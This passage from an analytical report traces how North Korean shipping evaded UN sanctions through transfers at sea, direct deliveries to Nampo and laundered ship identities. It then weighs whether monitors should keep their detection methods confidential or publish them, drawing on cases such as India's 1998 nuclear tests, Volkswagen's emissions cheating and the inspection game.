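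Chinese officials told the Panel in 2023 that they had preliminarily found no record of these tankers entering or leaving a Chinese port since 2020. That could be true even if every image is genuine, because a ship can anchor in a bay for weeks without entering a port. The bay protected the tankers from patrols but became a known place to look for them.

From December 2021, cargo ships met for transfers in North Korea's own waters, around the island of Ch'o-do, about 50 kilometres south-west of Nampo, the country's main western port. Some worked in groups of three, with what looked like floating cranes. The UN Panel of Experts called this a new method. The Panel also inferred that tankers might be collecting fuel close to North Korea, because two of them returned to port quickly. The Pu Ryong unloaded at Nampo on 3 and 11 March 2022, and the Song Won on 3 and 14 March.

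| When | Where | What happened there | Panel's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Gulf of Tonkin | Most coal transfers | March 2019 |
| June to August 2018 | East China Sea | Oil transfers, some with small unidentified boats | March 2019 |
| 2019 | Ningbo-Zhoushan and Lianyungang | Coal transfers increased as those in the Gulf of Tonkin fell | March 2020 |
| July to September 2019 | Territorial waters of various states | Tankers and other ships avoided pursuit | March 2020 |
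| From 2020 | Sansha Bay | Tankers waited between deliveries | From 2020 |
| December 2021 | Taiwan Strait | Tankers passed oil along a chain of ships | September 2022 |
| December 2021 to June 2022 | Bo Hai, off the Chinese port of Huanghua | A North Korean coal ship made repeated visits | September 2022 |
| From December 2021 | Ch'o-do, North Korea | Cargo ships made transfers | September 2022 |
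| First half of 2023 | Sokdo-ri, North Korea, and Taishan Island, China | Transfers spread to new areas | September 2023 |

North Korean ships mostly used new locations in addition to the old ones. They were still unloading coal off Ningbo-Zhoushan in February 2022 and off Lianyungang that April, about two years after the Panel had published maps and pictures of both. Of the locations in the table, only the Gulf of Tonkin has a documented large decline in activity.

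### Straight into Nampo

Foreign tankers had usually supplied North Korea by meeting its tankers at sea. In 2019 many of them delivered the fuel directly to Nampo. A member state counted 64 such deliveries in the first ten months of the year. It estimated the total at between 560,000 and 1.531 million barrels, depending on whether the ships were a third full or 90 per cent full. Even the lower figure exceeds the annual cap of 500,000 barrels from all sources.

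North Korea's own tankers also continued to operate, making at least 157 deliveries in the same ten months, but in some months between June and October the foreign ships brought in more, according to American estimates. The Panel noted that direct delivery was more efficient than having tankers collect fuel at sea and bring it back to port.

Delivering to Nampo was more exposed, because tankers there unload through buoys connected to underwater pipes and have to stop at a fixed point that satellites can photograph repeatedly. In March 2019 the UN Panel of Experts published images of this terminal and called it a hub for illegal transfers. The tanker Sen Lin 01 had been going there since January and had made at least 15 visits by July. Others, including the Vifine, the Hokong and the Unica, began delivering there after the Panel published the images.

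The ships did conceal some of their movements. The Sen Lin 01's AIS record has a gap of more than ten months, and the Tianyou sent almost no signal from December 2018. Ownership was even harder to trace. The Tianyou's manager told the UN Panel of Experts that the ship had been sold in May 2019, two months before its first known delivery. The buyer and seller, both Hong Kong companies, were both dissolved on 22 November 2019. A broker who had sold another tanker, the New Regent, said he had lost the buyer's details when he replaced his phone.

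The New Regent had been on the UN list since October 2018 but still made at least two deliveries to Nampo between May and July 2019. Hiding who owned these ships evidently mattered more than hiding where they went. In December 2019 Sierra Leone's maritime administration reported deliveries by five ships that had flown its flag, although none of the reports met the Council's 30-day deadline.

The United States calculated that all deliveries up to October 2019 came to almost three times the annual cap if the tankers were a third full, and almost eight times if they were full. China and Russia asked for more conclusive evidence, as Russia had the year before. The estimates still depended on assumed loads, but the 64 foreign deliveries made it harder to avoid the conclusion that the cap had been exceeded.

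The direct deliveries ended when North Korea closed its borders because of COVID-19. The Panel began to call the ships "former direct delivery vessels", and several of them went back to meeting North Korean tankers at sea. The quarantine rules are a simpler explanation for this return than exposure is.

### Coal on open barges

Coal exports also became more visible in 2019. From May, Chinese-built self-propelled barges loaded coal at Nampo and Taean. Some carried it directly to three ports in Hangzhou Bay, south of Shanghai, and others took it up the Yangtze River. Some of the barges were more than 100 metres long, and their holds had no covers, so the coal was visible from above. A member state told the UN Panel of Experts that at least 540,000 tons had gone to China this way in 47 shipments between May and August.

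The barges had MMSI numbers but no IMO numbers, so they were as hard to look up as the small boats in the East China Sea. At least 37 different barges took part between May and September, so a monitor that identified one had found only a small part of the trade. One barge, the Xin Da Hai, appeared on a commercial tracking platform during a voyage to Nampo in June. It sent no signal from 1 July, and on 18 July it was loading coal at Nampo again.

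An even larger group of barges carried sand, which the Council had also banned. In May 2019 more than 92 of them loaded sand from dredgers off Haeju, on North Korea's west coast, and sailed for China. The Panel checked the member state's account against a commercial satellite platform, and the routes matched. China replied that it could not trace the voyages or confirm that the sand had reached its ports.

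Direct barge shipments accounted for only about 15 per cent of the estimated 3.7 million tons of coal that North Korea exported between January and August 2019. Most of the rest passed from North Korean ships to Chinese barges at sea. These transfers were getting larger. The Panel had previously seen small vessels collecting the coal, but now it found bulk carriers with two or three times the capacity of the North Korean ships. Some members of the Panel wanted more corroboration of the coal figures, most of which came from a single government.

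In these cases the smugglers seem to have chosen volume over secrecy. They could have used more small boats and met farther from port, but they would have needed more voyages to move the same cargo.

### "In the same places"

In September 2022 the UN Panel of Experts wrote that in the oil and coal trades, in general, the same entities, networks and vessels were evading sanctions "using the same methodologies and in the same places". This fits poorly with the idea of constant adaptation, though the Panel added that it had received reports of new methods for importing oil and was investigating new vessels.

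The New Konk and the Vifine, for example, were still doing business two and a half years after a member state photographed them transferring oil in June 2019. The Vifine, one of the tankers that delivered to Nampo, later joined the North Korean fleet as the Un Hung. On 21 January 2022 a satellite photographed the two ships together again, after a chain of transfers that had begun in the Taiwan Strait. The New Konk was using a false identity by then.

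The coal trade has a similar example. In March 2019 the Panel published a picture of a cargo ship called the Forever Lucky, which it linked to illegal coal exports. A ship with the same IMO number, by then North Korean and called the Thae Song 8, unloaded coal off Ningbo-Zhoushan in February 2022. It then picked up bagged cargo at the Chinese port of Yantai. China confirmed the port call and said the cargo was urea, a fertiliser.

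The new oil method in the Panel's qualification was harder to detect. A member state reported that North Korea had refitted some cargo ships to carry fuel, and described two ways of doing it:

1. Workers convert the cargo holds and ballast tanks into oil tanks, and pour concrete into the bottom of the ship to keep it balanced.
2. The crew washes out the ballast tanks, which normally hold seawater for stability, and fills them with oil. Ordinary cargo in the holds then keeps the ship balanced.

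A ship refitted by the second method still carries cargo and looks like a cargo ship, so estimates of North Korea's fuel imports, which usually count tankers, would miss it. The Panel thought the refits might explain why fuel prices in the country had stayed fairly stable although fewer tankers were arriving, but the information was preliminary and the Panel was still investigating.

### New ships for known ones

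Operators could also replace a ship that had been listed or exposed. UN sanctions prohibit North Korea from buying ships, new or used, but its suppliers could buy them through companies in other countries. The Rui Hong 916 was a Japanese vessel called the Taiyo Maru No. 2 until its sale in January 2019. It then passed through the Fujian Yihe shipyard, where the New Konk later got its green deck. It was supplying a North Korean tanker by the end of May.

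In June 2019 a buyer paid 17 million yuan (about $2.5 million) at auction for the bulk carrier Fu Xing 12, which was supposed to be scrapped. That was more than three times the advertised price. A maritime database recorded the ship as broken up, but in August it left a shipyard near Ningbo under another name and sailed to North Korea. On 9 November it left Nampo loaded with coal, which it delivered to Ningbo four days later. The ship carried two AIS transponders and used four names and three flags during these voyages. A member state judged that North Korea had acquired it, and a database now lists it as the North Korean ship Su Ri Bong.

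North Korea also took over ships that had already been exposed. The tanker Wan Heng 11 belonged to a Chinese company, which had leased it in November 2017 to a Hong Kong firm that supplied its own crew. After the ship made a transfer to a North Korean tanker in February 2018, Belize cancelled its registration and the UN listed it. The Chinese owner tried to get it back, but the lessee did not answer. In June the tanker began broadcasting as the North Korean ship Kum Jin Gang. North Korea's flag kept it from counting as stateless, and it got fuel and supplies in the country's ports. By September 2019 it was exchanging oil with another listed tanker.

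In 2022 the UN Panel of Experts listed 14 vessels, four of them tankers, that had officially joined the North Korean fleet since 2020. Twelve of the 14 had already appeared in the Panel's reports, in some cases because the Panel had been following the purchase. Buying ships that investigators already know does little to avoid detection, but it may be a cheap way to add capacity.

Some of the foreign suppliers' ships were scrapped instead. The Joffa arrived at a scrapyard in Bangladesh in April 2022 and the Xiang Shun in June, after the Panel had linked them to a chain of illicit oil transfers. By the following year, two more tankers from the same investigations had been scrapped. The Panel described an emerging trend of scrapping older vessels after their exposure. The ships were old and might soon have been scrapped anyway, and the Panel did not say what the owners had planned before the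 exposure.

Between January and May 2023, North Korea acquired 14 more vessels, as many as the UN Panel of Experts had listed for the whole period from 2020 to mid-2022. According to the Panel, about 80 per cent of them had been Chinese coastal ships, up from about half in 2022. Most had no IMO number, and databases held little or no record of their movements or owners. Some could be identified only once they began transmitting in North Korean waters. Analysts therefore had very little information about these ships, unlike those on the earlier list. They were also newer and larger than earlier purchases, and most were cargo ships rather than tankers.

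Sellers can also use temporary registration. The Pacific island state of Niue registered the cargo ship An Hai 6 for a single delivery voyage to a new owner. Niue cancelled the registration on 23 May 2022, after receiving notice that the ship had reached its destination country. AIS data showed that it had never arrived. By mid-June it was outside the lock gate at Nampo, loaded with cargo.

The fleet figures are imprecise because North Korea often registers ships long after it acquires them and backdates the entry. The Diamond 8 was officially a North Korean ship called the Nam Dae Bong from August 2021, but the International Maritime Organization's website did not show this until 2023. The Panel's 2022 list therefore omitted it, and investigators were still describing it as a foreign tanker when it was sheltering in Sansha Bay. Such delays may partly explain the apparent surge in 2023, but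 they would not explain the growing share of Chinese coastal ships.

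## The case for keeping detection methods confidential

Some ships working for North Korea stopped going silent and began to send false signals, and operators gave listed tankers new numbers. Anyone who thinks a monitor should keep its methods confidential can point to changes like these. The argument needs three things to be true:

- Evaders learn from what monitors reveal.
- Changing a tactic costs an evader less than finding a new detection method costs the monitor.
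- The monitor has only a few methods, so it cannot afford to lose one.

If all three hold, a published method produces one round of findings and then stops working, while a confidential one keeps catching people.

### Whether evaders learn from what monitors reveal

In March 2019 the UN Panel of Experts reported that shipowners who laundered their ships' identities wanted the new numbers "to avoid repeat detection", which means they had worked out how their ships were caught.

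The best objection is in the summary of the same report. Two business networks, Glocom and Malaysia-Korea Partners, were still operating internationally after the Panel had written about their illicit activities. Some evaders apparently continue even after reading about themselves. Others don't need a report, because they learn that someone has identified their ship when a port refuses it entry.

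Nuclear testing provides a clearer case of learning. In late 1995, American satellites photographed activity at Pokhran, India's test site in the Thar Desert, and officials feared that India was about to test a weapon. Declassified records edited by Burr (2013) for the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show how hard the pictures were to interpret. Staff at the US arms control agency exchanged e-mails about cables on the ground that seemed to change shape from one image to the next and might have led to a test device.

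In mid-December the American ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed the Indian prime minister's principal secretary a satellite photograph of the site and warned that a test would backfire. The State Department wanted to avoid public statements, which it thought "would be counterproductive", but the *New York Times* published the story on 15 December. The prime minister, Narasimha Rao, did not go ahead with a test.

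A new Indian government held nuclear tests in May 1998, and Washington had no warning. Clark (2021), writing for an association of former American intelligence officers, described how India hid the preparations. Crews worked at night and put heavy equipment back in its usual parking spot by dawn. They hung camouflage netting over the shafts and used sand and local plants to cover the cables, which the Americans had puzzled over in 1995. They used code words in case the Americans were listening, and called one shaft "White House". Scientists travelled to the site in small groups, pretending to be on their way to conferences.

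George Tenet, the director of the CIA, asked a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, to find out what had gone wrong and report within ten days. The report remained secret, but Jeremiah presented his main conclusions to reporters on 2 June, and *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998) summarised them for the US Congress. Jeremiah said that analysts had not taken the governing party's election promises on nuclear weapons seriously, because they assumed that Indian politicians thought as they did. He also said that the agencies collected far more satellite pictures than they could examine, which left "an awful lot of stuff on the cutting room floor". He recommended that they bring in outside experts, train more analysts and coordinate their collection better.

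He told the reporters that India had taken care to avoid any signs it might have learned were useful to the Americans in 1995 and 1996. He thought the United States had probably suffered a little from showing what it could see. But he also thought the confrontation had probably prevented a test, and that intelligence has no value unless somebody uses it. When a reporter asked how much of the 1998 surprise was an American failure and how much an Indian success, he said about equal.

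This is good evidence that a government will study a disclosure and act on it. The photograph's importance is harder to judge. Best pointed out that India had also surprised the United States with its first nuclear test in 1974, and he wrote only that the 1995 protest "may" have given India some insight into American methods. According to Burr, satellites took pictures in 1998 that could have given a warning, but nobody analysed them in time. Jeremiah said only one analyst was regularly assigned to the task.

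The benefit of the disclosure is uncertain too. In January 1996 a State Department analyst judged that it would be "vintage Rao" to let the scientists prepare for a test without authorising one. If the analyst was right, India might have held back in 1995 even without seeing a photograph.

Keeping the picture from the public would not have solved the problem either, because Wisner showed it in a private meeting. Even a monitor that publishes nothing has to confront the government it accuses, which has the most reason to study the evidence.

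### What each side pays when a method becomes known

Volkswagen's engineers defeated an emissions test that the US government had published. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) measured emissions while a car ran on a dynamometer, a device like a treadmill, and followed a fixed pattern of speeds called a drive cycle. *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, a Justice Department press release from January 2017, describes the scheme. The engineers could not design a diesel engine that would both meet new American limits on nitrogen oxides and sell well, so they wrote software that detected a test by "recognizing the standard published drive cycles". The software switched the car's pollution controls fully on during a test and cut them back on the road, where the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

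The company put the software in about 590,000 cars sold in the United States, starting with the 2009 model year. The software was also easy to adjust. In 2014 the engineers added a check on the angle of the steering wheel, which helps detect a test because nobody needs to steer on a dynamometer, and sent it to existing cars as a software update. They did this because parts had been failing and they suspected that running in test mode was straining the exhaust system, not in response to the regulators.

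All this fits the claim that evasion takes less effort than detection. The EPA had tested Volkswagen's cars the way the company's engineers expected, and the cheating went on for years. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed it by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads, and they published their results in March 2014. Volkswagen then gave regulators false explanations until it admitted the cheating in September 2015.

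The EPA's response to Volkswagen's emissions cheating is close to what supporters of confidentiality recommend. Daly and Krisher (2015), in *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating*, reported that the agency would add road tests to the standard ones and had told carmakers so in a letter. But it refused to describe the new tests. "They don't need to know," said Chris Grundler, who ran its office of transportation and air quality, according to Good Morning America's *EPA expands emissions testing procedures amid VW scandal*. In remarks carried by Bloomberg, he told reporters that carmakers only needed to know that the agency would keep their cars a little longer and drive them more.

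Yet the new method had not been hard to find. The EPA was already testing heavy trucks on the road, and Grundler told reporters that the problem was "where we deploy those resources", not equipment or technology. The agency had left out passenger diesels because they produced far less than 1 per cent of vehicle emissions of nitrogen oxides and other pollutants. Publishing the method did not make it useless, either. Volkswagen's settlement with the government requires the company to test its cars with the same type of portable equipment that exposed its cheating. A carmaker could try to write software that detects a road test, but a test that looks like ordinary driving is much harder to detect.

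Keeping the original test secret would also have been impractical, because engineers need to know what an engine has to achieve, and an emissions limit means little unless the regulator says how it will measure emissions. Secrecy is easier to justify for the extra checks the EPA added, which were meant to catch cheating and set no new limit.

Sanctions evaders at sea could easily change a transponder's flag digits, but laundering a ship's identity could take months in a shipyard. If publishing a method forces evaders to do something that slow and expensive, publication may be worthwhile even if the method becomes less effective.

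Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure*, written for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, an American defence think tank, makes a related argument about weapons. A government can reveal part of a new capability so that its rivals spend money defending against something they only partly understand. This works only if the rivals remain partly ignorant, so the argument supports revealing that a method exists more than it supports explaining how it works.

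### How many methods a monitor can afford to lose

Armed forces face a similar choice over secret equipment. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2019) examines clandestine capabilities, meaning military capabilities that rely on secrecy to be effective. Revealing one may help an adversary find a way to weaken it, but an adversary that doesn't know about it has no reason to be impressed. Green and Long argue that a state in a long peacetime rivalry may gain political advantages by showing what it can do, whereas most earlier scholars thought states had few incentives to reveal such capabilities. States are more likely to reveal a capability that can potentially be duplicated and that the adversary may not be able to counter.

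Both conditions are useful for a monitor. The equivalent of a capability that can be duplicated would be a detection method with a substitute that the monitor could use if it lost the first. Several companies sell satellite images, and a tanker unloading at the fixed buoys off Nampo can hardly avoid being photographed, so a monitor loses little by admitting that it looks there. An informant in an oil broker's office is different, because there may be only one, and the broker can dismiss him as soon as he is discovered.

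Green and Long's main case study was the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. *Article Review 145* (Holmes 2020) recounts that the early submarines had short-range missiles and had to sail fairly close to the American coast. Later missiles could reach much further, which allowed the submarines to roam more widely. But the Soviet navy kept them closer to home, where aircraft and surface ships could protect them, partly because Western submarine hunting was improving. The Soviet Union could adapt to what it believed its adversary could do, even without a published manual.

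Holmes, who teaches at the US Naval War College, thought a navy could combine disclosure with secrecy, for instance by letting its rivals know that it can hit a ship at a certain distance while hiding the technical data on the missile and its sensors. He added that secrecy can make a weapon less effective, because crews who never practise with it under realistic conditions may use it badly. Similarly, a detection method that only a few people use could contain errors that nobody notices until an accused government finds them.

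The claim that a monitor has few methods also fits the North Korean case poorly. When one kind of evidence failed, investigators could often use another, as they did with the photograph of the Yuk Tung. A new monitor, such as one for an AI agreement, might start with far fewer methods. Losing one would then matter much more, so the argument for secrecy would be stronger in the monitor's first years than later.

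### Why governments hold back what they know

Much of what an international monitor knows comes from governments, which can stop supplying it. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argued that governments often want to expose other states' violations but hold back because doing so would reveal how they found out. Publishing a sharp satellite photograph reveals how much detail the satellite can capture, and quoting a telephone call reveals that it was intercepted. An international body can reduce this problem if it can analyse secret information, act on it and keep it from spreading.

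To test the theory, Carnegie and Carson compiled data on intelligence disclosures and examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that governments shared more intelligence with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, when the agency became better at protecting it. They also linked the change to a fall in suspected undeclared nuclear facilities. The increase in sharing is the more direct test of their theory, because many other pressures affect whether a country builds a secret facility.

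The finding supports confidentiality for a somewhat different reason than the argument about evaders does. The monitor keeps secrets mainly to reassure those who supply its information, and it would need to do so even if no violator ever read a report. Acton (2014) reached a similar view of arms control in *International Verification and Intelligence*. He considered intelligence sharing risky for both the agencies that provide it and the organisations that receive it, but critical to effective verification.

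Carnegie and Carson acknowledged that protecting suppliers has drawbacks. Governments with good intelligence gain influence over the international body because they decide what it gets to see. The Panel had a version of this problem, since it relied on one government for most of its coal figures. Secrecy also conflicts with the openness that such bodies are supposed to stand for, and it can spread beyond the intelligence itself. According to *Intel Inside* (Hibbs 2012), the IAEA's specialists changed its system of nuclear inspections without explaining the changes even to its member states.

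In another study, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson go further and argue that publicising violations can weaken international rules, because it shows that more states break them than people had thought and makes the violations look more threatening to others. They expect enforcers who understand this to publicise selectively. But this is a reason to withhold findings, and a monitor could do that while being quite open about its methods. It could also withhold too many findings, since states create a monitor in order to hear about violations.

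### Leaks from the Panel and attacks on it

The UN Panel of Experts had its own confidential information to protect. In the first footnote of its March 2019 report, the Panel complained that cyberattacks "continued to hamper its ability to report" on the sanctions and that unauthorised disclosures of "Committee proceedings and Panel internal reports and activities" were damaging.

The Panel's complaint about leaks concerned internal work and the committee's deliberations. It did not mention detection methods, and a few pages later the Panel reproduced the tracks that had exposed the Yuk Tung and named the commercial services that supplied them. But the Panel's "activities" could include investigations still under way, and leaks about those could do harm. The Panel gave its report to the 1718 Committee on 1 February 2019, the committee considered it on 21 February, and the Security Council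 issued it in March. A leak during those weeks could have warned a shipowner that the Panel wanted his vessel listed, giving him time to sell or rename it. Keeping an unfinished case confidential prevents this, and the monitor can still explain its methods once the case is public.

The cyberattacks point to a risk of relying on secrecy, though the Panel did not name the attackers or describe what they took. A monitor with confidential methods has to defend them against governments with capable hackers. If it fails, violators may learn methods that are still hidden from everyone else.

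## The case for publishing detection methods

The UN Panel of Experts had no power to stop ships or to detain or fine anyone, so its findings had an effect only when a port, flag registry, insurer or oil trader acted on them. People who want monitors to publish their methods point to this weakness and argue that outsiders can act only on what they can read. They also argue that governments will not accept a finding they cannot check, and that an inspection rule deters better when everyone knows it.

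### Registries and traders

Some of these outsiders did act. Panama removed the Shang Yuan Bao from its ship registry, Belize removed the Wan Heng 11, and the Maldives denied that the Xin Yuan 18 was its ship. The oil trader Hin Leong stopped ship-to-ship transfers and left the East China Sea.

The registries that answered the Panel's survey were not monitoring their own ships' AIS signals, so they needed someone else to alert them. A ship's name would have been enough for that, but publishing the method as well can help officials find ships that nobody has named yet. A port officer who knows how investigators exposed the Yuk Tung's false identity can turn away that ship and also compare the next tanker's AIS history with the register.

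The UN Panel of Experts was counting on this kind of help. It had argued in its 2018 final report that smuggling through offshore companies called for "far greater private sector due diligence, information-sharing and self-policing", and it repeated the point a year later. Traders could hardly have adopted the AIS switch-off clause without knowing that smugglers turned off their transponders.

Others can also keep using a published method after the monitor shuts down. Russia ended the Panel's mandate in 2024, but the Open Source Centre was still matching AIS tracks to satellite images two years later. If the method had been confidential, it might have stayed in the Panel's files.

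The early cases don't fit this argument well, because action came before publication. Panama removed the Shang Yuan Bao six months before the Panel published its account of the ship, and Hin Leong withdrew three months before the report that described its part in the Yuk Tung affair. Hin Leong had been answering the Panel's private questions. It is less clear what prompted Panama, but it wasn't the Panel's report. So a monitor can sometimes get results with a letter, but it can't write to a trader it doesn't know about.

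### The detention of the Prada

South Korea's detention of the cargo ship Prada in 2026 looks like a better example, because it came after publication. Lee (2026) reports in the American military newspaper Stars and Stripes that the Open Source Centre tracked the Prada and five other ships from September 2024 as they unloaded North Korean coal at Chinese ports, and published its findings on 7 May 2025. Satellite images showed the Prada, then named Sophia, loading coal at Nampo in September and December 2024.

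Chinese and Russian inspectors had boarded the ship before South Korea detained it. The Maritime Executive's *South Korea Confirms Detaining Vessel Smuggling for North Korea* (2026) reported that the Chinese inspectors recorded 20 deficiencies in November 2024, between the two coal loadings. The Russian inspectors recorded 65 in November 2025, six months after the Centre's report was published, and the ship cleared them within six days. These were port safety inspections, which focus more on a ship's condition than on where it has been.

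The Prada also stopped at Busan in South Korea that November. It arrived from the Russian port of Nakhodka and left about five hours later, giving Weda in Indonesia as its next destination, according to PortNews' *South Korea confirms four-month detention of Tanzania-flagged bulker Prada* (2026). It returned to South Korea in March 2026, to Pyeongtaek, where the authorities investigated and detained it. They confirmed the detention only in July. According to Shim's *South Korea detains Tanzania-flagged ship over North sanctions*, a ministry official said the investigation began from "information indicating that it had previously been involved" in violations, but he did not say where the information came from.

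The Centre's report could have been all or part of that information. But the report was already public when the ship called at Busan and left again. Five hours may have been too short to organise a detention, or nobody may have checked. Between the two visits, in December 2025, the United States asked the 1718 Committee to list the Prada and six other ships. South Korea, then a member of the Security Council, sat on the committee. The official's words are consistent with the information coming from the American request, the Centre's report or private intelligence.

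The report had not led to the ship losing its registration. In 2025 the United States urged flag registries to remove ships on evidence of smuggling without waiting for the UN to list them, according to Lloyd's List's *US accuses China of ‘looking the other way’ on North Korean imports*. The Prada falsely claimed a Guyanese flag that year. In July 2026 it was on the Zanzibar register, under the flag of Tanzania. Either the registry had not read the Centre's findings or the findings had not deterred it.

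Ports have also acted without any published report. South Korea had seized another cargo ship, the De Yi, in March 2024, and Radio Free Asia's *Seoul sanctions Hong Kong shipping firm over North Korea breach* reported that it did so at the request of the United States. The South Korean government had received intelligence about the ship, according to The Korea Daily's *South Korea imposes sanctions on Hong Kong company, North Korean ship*. South Korea later sanctioned the ship's Hong Kong owner and the North Korean vessel that had supplied the coal.

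Cambodia has seized three ships carrying North Korean cargo, and an American government memorandum credits this to US security assistance. The Korea Herald's *Cambodia seized 3 vessels carrying N. Korean cargo* (2026) notes that the memorandum does not name the ships or the cargo or give dates. These cases show that a port can act on a private tip, and that such tips go to countries that receive American security assistance, as both of these do. As far as outsiders know, an insurer in London or a registry in Zanzibar has no such arrangement and would have to rely on published information.

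### Governments that doubt the evidence

The United States told the Panel on 6 July 2018 that North Korea had exceeded its annual limit on refined petroleum. It had counted 89 visits by North Korean tankers to the country's ports from January through May. On 30 July Russia asked for an explanation of the projection and said the amounts governments had officially reported to the committee were still below the limit. In September the United States sent photographs and three estimates. Russia called the information "fragmentary" and asked for a full investigation by the Panel, with conclusions.

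In June 2019, the United States tried again to get the committee to declare a breach, and 25 other governments signed the complaint. Russia called a decision premature and China said it needed more evidence. The two countries blocked the declaration, as they had in July 2018, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and Russia thwart US-led bid to call out North Korea*.

Publication helped with the part of this dispute that was about method. The American tables from July and September 2018 gave different volumes for tankers a third full, which could have looked like carelessness or dishonesty. The Panel printed the figures and explained in a footnote that the Americans had apparently divided by three in July and multiplied by 0.33 in September.

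The Security Council set the cap in barrels, but governments reported their deliveries in tons, and nobody had agreed how many barrels make a ton. The UN Panel of Experts used about 7.62 barrels per ton in its 2020 report, while noting that an industry standard was 8.0 and that individual fuels ranged from 6.4 to 8.4. A couple of its own experts disagreed with the basis of the calculation. The Panel again asked the committee to choose a single rate.

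Because the Panel published its figures, a reader can take the argument further than the Panel did:

1. Russia and China reported deliveries of about 53,600 tons for 2019, with the Russian figures running to the end of November. At the Panel's rate this is about 409,000 barrels.
2. That left room for about 91,000 more barrels under the cap of 500,000.
3. Foreign tankers made 64 direct deliveries to North Korea in the first ten months of the year. If they were a third full, they carried 560,000 barrels.
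4. To keep within the remaining 91,000 barrels, they would have had to arrive about 5 per cent full.

Smugglers would not make 64 tanker deliveries to Nampo to bring in so little fuel. The calculation assumes that none of the officially reported fuel travelled on the same ships, and it excludes fuel brought in by North Korea's own tankers. A sceptical foreign ministry could repeat it without accepting the American assumption about how much each tanker carried, but would still have to trust the count of 64 deliveries, which depends on a government's images and data.

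Russia's point about official reports is different, because evidence can't refute it. If only the amounts that governments report count towards the cap, smuggled fuel will almost never count.

China's requests for information may sometimes have been sincere. The committee decides by unanimity, so one member can stop a listing by placing a hold on it. TRT World's *China delays US bid to blacklist ships, companies over North Korea* reported that in early 2018 China put a hold on an American request to list 33 ships and 27 companies and gave no reason. It added that members often use holds to get more information. On 30 March the committee listed 27 ships, apparently from a shortened version of the same request. China had dropped its objection to most of the list within weeks, whether because of evidence or bargaining.

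### Briefings to the Security Council

In 2025, after the Panel had ended, the Open Source Centre showed the Security Council that six ships had made at least 18 voyages from North Korean ports, all but one of which ended at a Chinese port. The Centre's James Byrne briefed the Council again on 30 April 2026, with new satellite images and AIS records.

A month later, ten governments and the European Union's diplomatic service endorsed the second briefing in the *Joint Statement on DPRK Sanctions Accountability* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). They described the evidence as images of ships, reconstructed voyages, signs of AIS manipulation and an analysis of port calls. Analysts had been publishing the methods behind this evidence for years, so any delegation could have hired a specialist to repeat them. The governments also gave the names and IMO numbers of five ships involved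 in recent months.

At the April meeting, the American representative, Jennifer Locetta, called the evidence irrefutable. ABC Color's *EEUU acusa en ONU a Rusia y a China de permitir violaciones* (2026) reports that Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, accused the former Panel of spreading biased information and called the arrangements that had replaced it illegitimate. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the United States to reflect on its own conduct and accept its historical responsibility, according to Voice of America's Korean service. Neither account mentions either ambassador disputing a particular image or voyage.

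Russia's objection shifted from the numbers themselves in 2018 to who was entitled to produce them in 2026. This may mean that the evidence had become too good to dispute in detail. But Russia had also begun buying North Korean arms by then, which would give it a reason to reject the monitors whatever they found.

The committee did not list the ships. In July 2026 the United States nominated seven more vessels, citing Byrne's April briefing, and asked for the usual procedure, which passes a request unless a member objects within five days. The seven from December were still waiting, according to Cho Sang-jin of VOA. The committee's 13 November update amended one existing entry, according to *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026), a notice on Mr. Sanctions. The three ships it listed in October 2018 appear to be the last it has added.

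Some of the paralysis came from disputes unrelated to ships. Council members could not agree in 2026 on who would lead their committees, and by August the deadlock had lasted a record eight months, according to Massoud's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026). In September Russia and China vetoed a panel of experts on Iran that 11 of the 15 members had voted for. According to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026), the two governments considered the Iran sanctions to have expired the year before, a legal position that a better detection method would not have changed.

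This is a serious objection to the claim that publication persuades. Defenders of the claim can reply that the 1718 Committee is the worst place to test it, since one member can block everything, and that governments outside the committee can act alone. Britain sanctioned the North Korean company Paekyangsan Shipping in May 2024 and the European Union followed in 2026, more than three years after the company's tanker delivered fuel to Nampo, according to PortNews' *EU sanctions North Korean shipowner over Russian fuel shipments to North Korea*. But these governments already wanted the sanctions enforced, and it is unclear what evidence they used. No government is known to have doubted a finding about North Korean shipping and changed its mind after reading how the investigators reached it.

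### Announcing the inspection rate

The deterrence argument comes from game theory and doesn't depend on persuading anyone. In the standard model, the inspection game, a would-be violator decides whether to cheat, knowing that an inspector may or may not come.

1. If he complies, he gains nothing and loses nothing.
2. If he cheats and no inspector comes, he gains *g*.
3. If he cheats and an inspector comes, he loses *L*. For the moment, assume that an inspection always finds the violation.
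4. Call the probability of an inspection *p*. On average, cheating brings him (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*.
5. This is below zero, and complying is the better choice, when *p* is greater than *g*/(*g* + *L*).

If a cheater gains 1 by getting away with it and loses 4 if caught, cheating has a negative expected value when the monitor inspects more than 20 per cent of the time. At 25 per cent, cheating is worth −0.25 on average. At 15 per cent, it is worth +0.25.

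The violator bases this calculation on the inspection rate he expects, which may differ from the real one. Suppose the monitor inspects a quarter of the time but keeps this secret, and the violator guesses one time in ten. He will cheat, and the monitor will catch him in a quarter of cases, although its inspection rate would have deterred him if he had known it. Secrecy can also help the monitor if violators overestimate how often it inspects, but relying on this is risky, particularly when violators share information and have years to learn.

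Announcing the rate also counters the monitor's temptation to save money by skipping inspections when it expects everyone to comply. Suppose that an inspection costs the monitor 1 and a missed violation does 10 worth of damage. If the monitor decides afresh each time, an inspection is worth its cost only when the chance of cheating is above one in ten. In equilibrium, the monitor inspects a fifth of the time and the violator cheats a tenth of the time. If the monitor instead publicly commits to a rate slightly above a fifth, it inspects about as often, but the violator does best by never cheating. For the commitment to be believable, outsiders need a way to confirm that the inspections took place.

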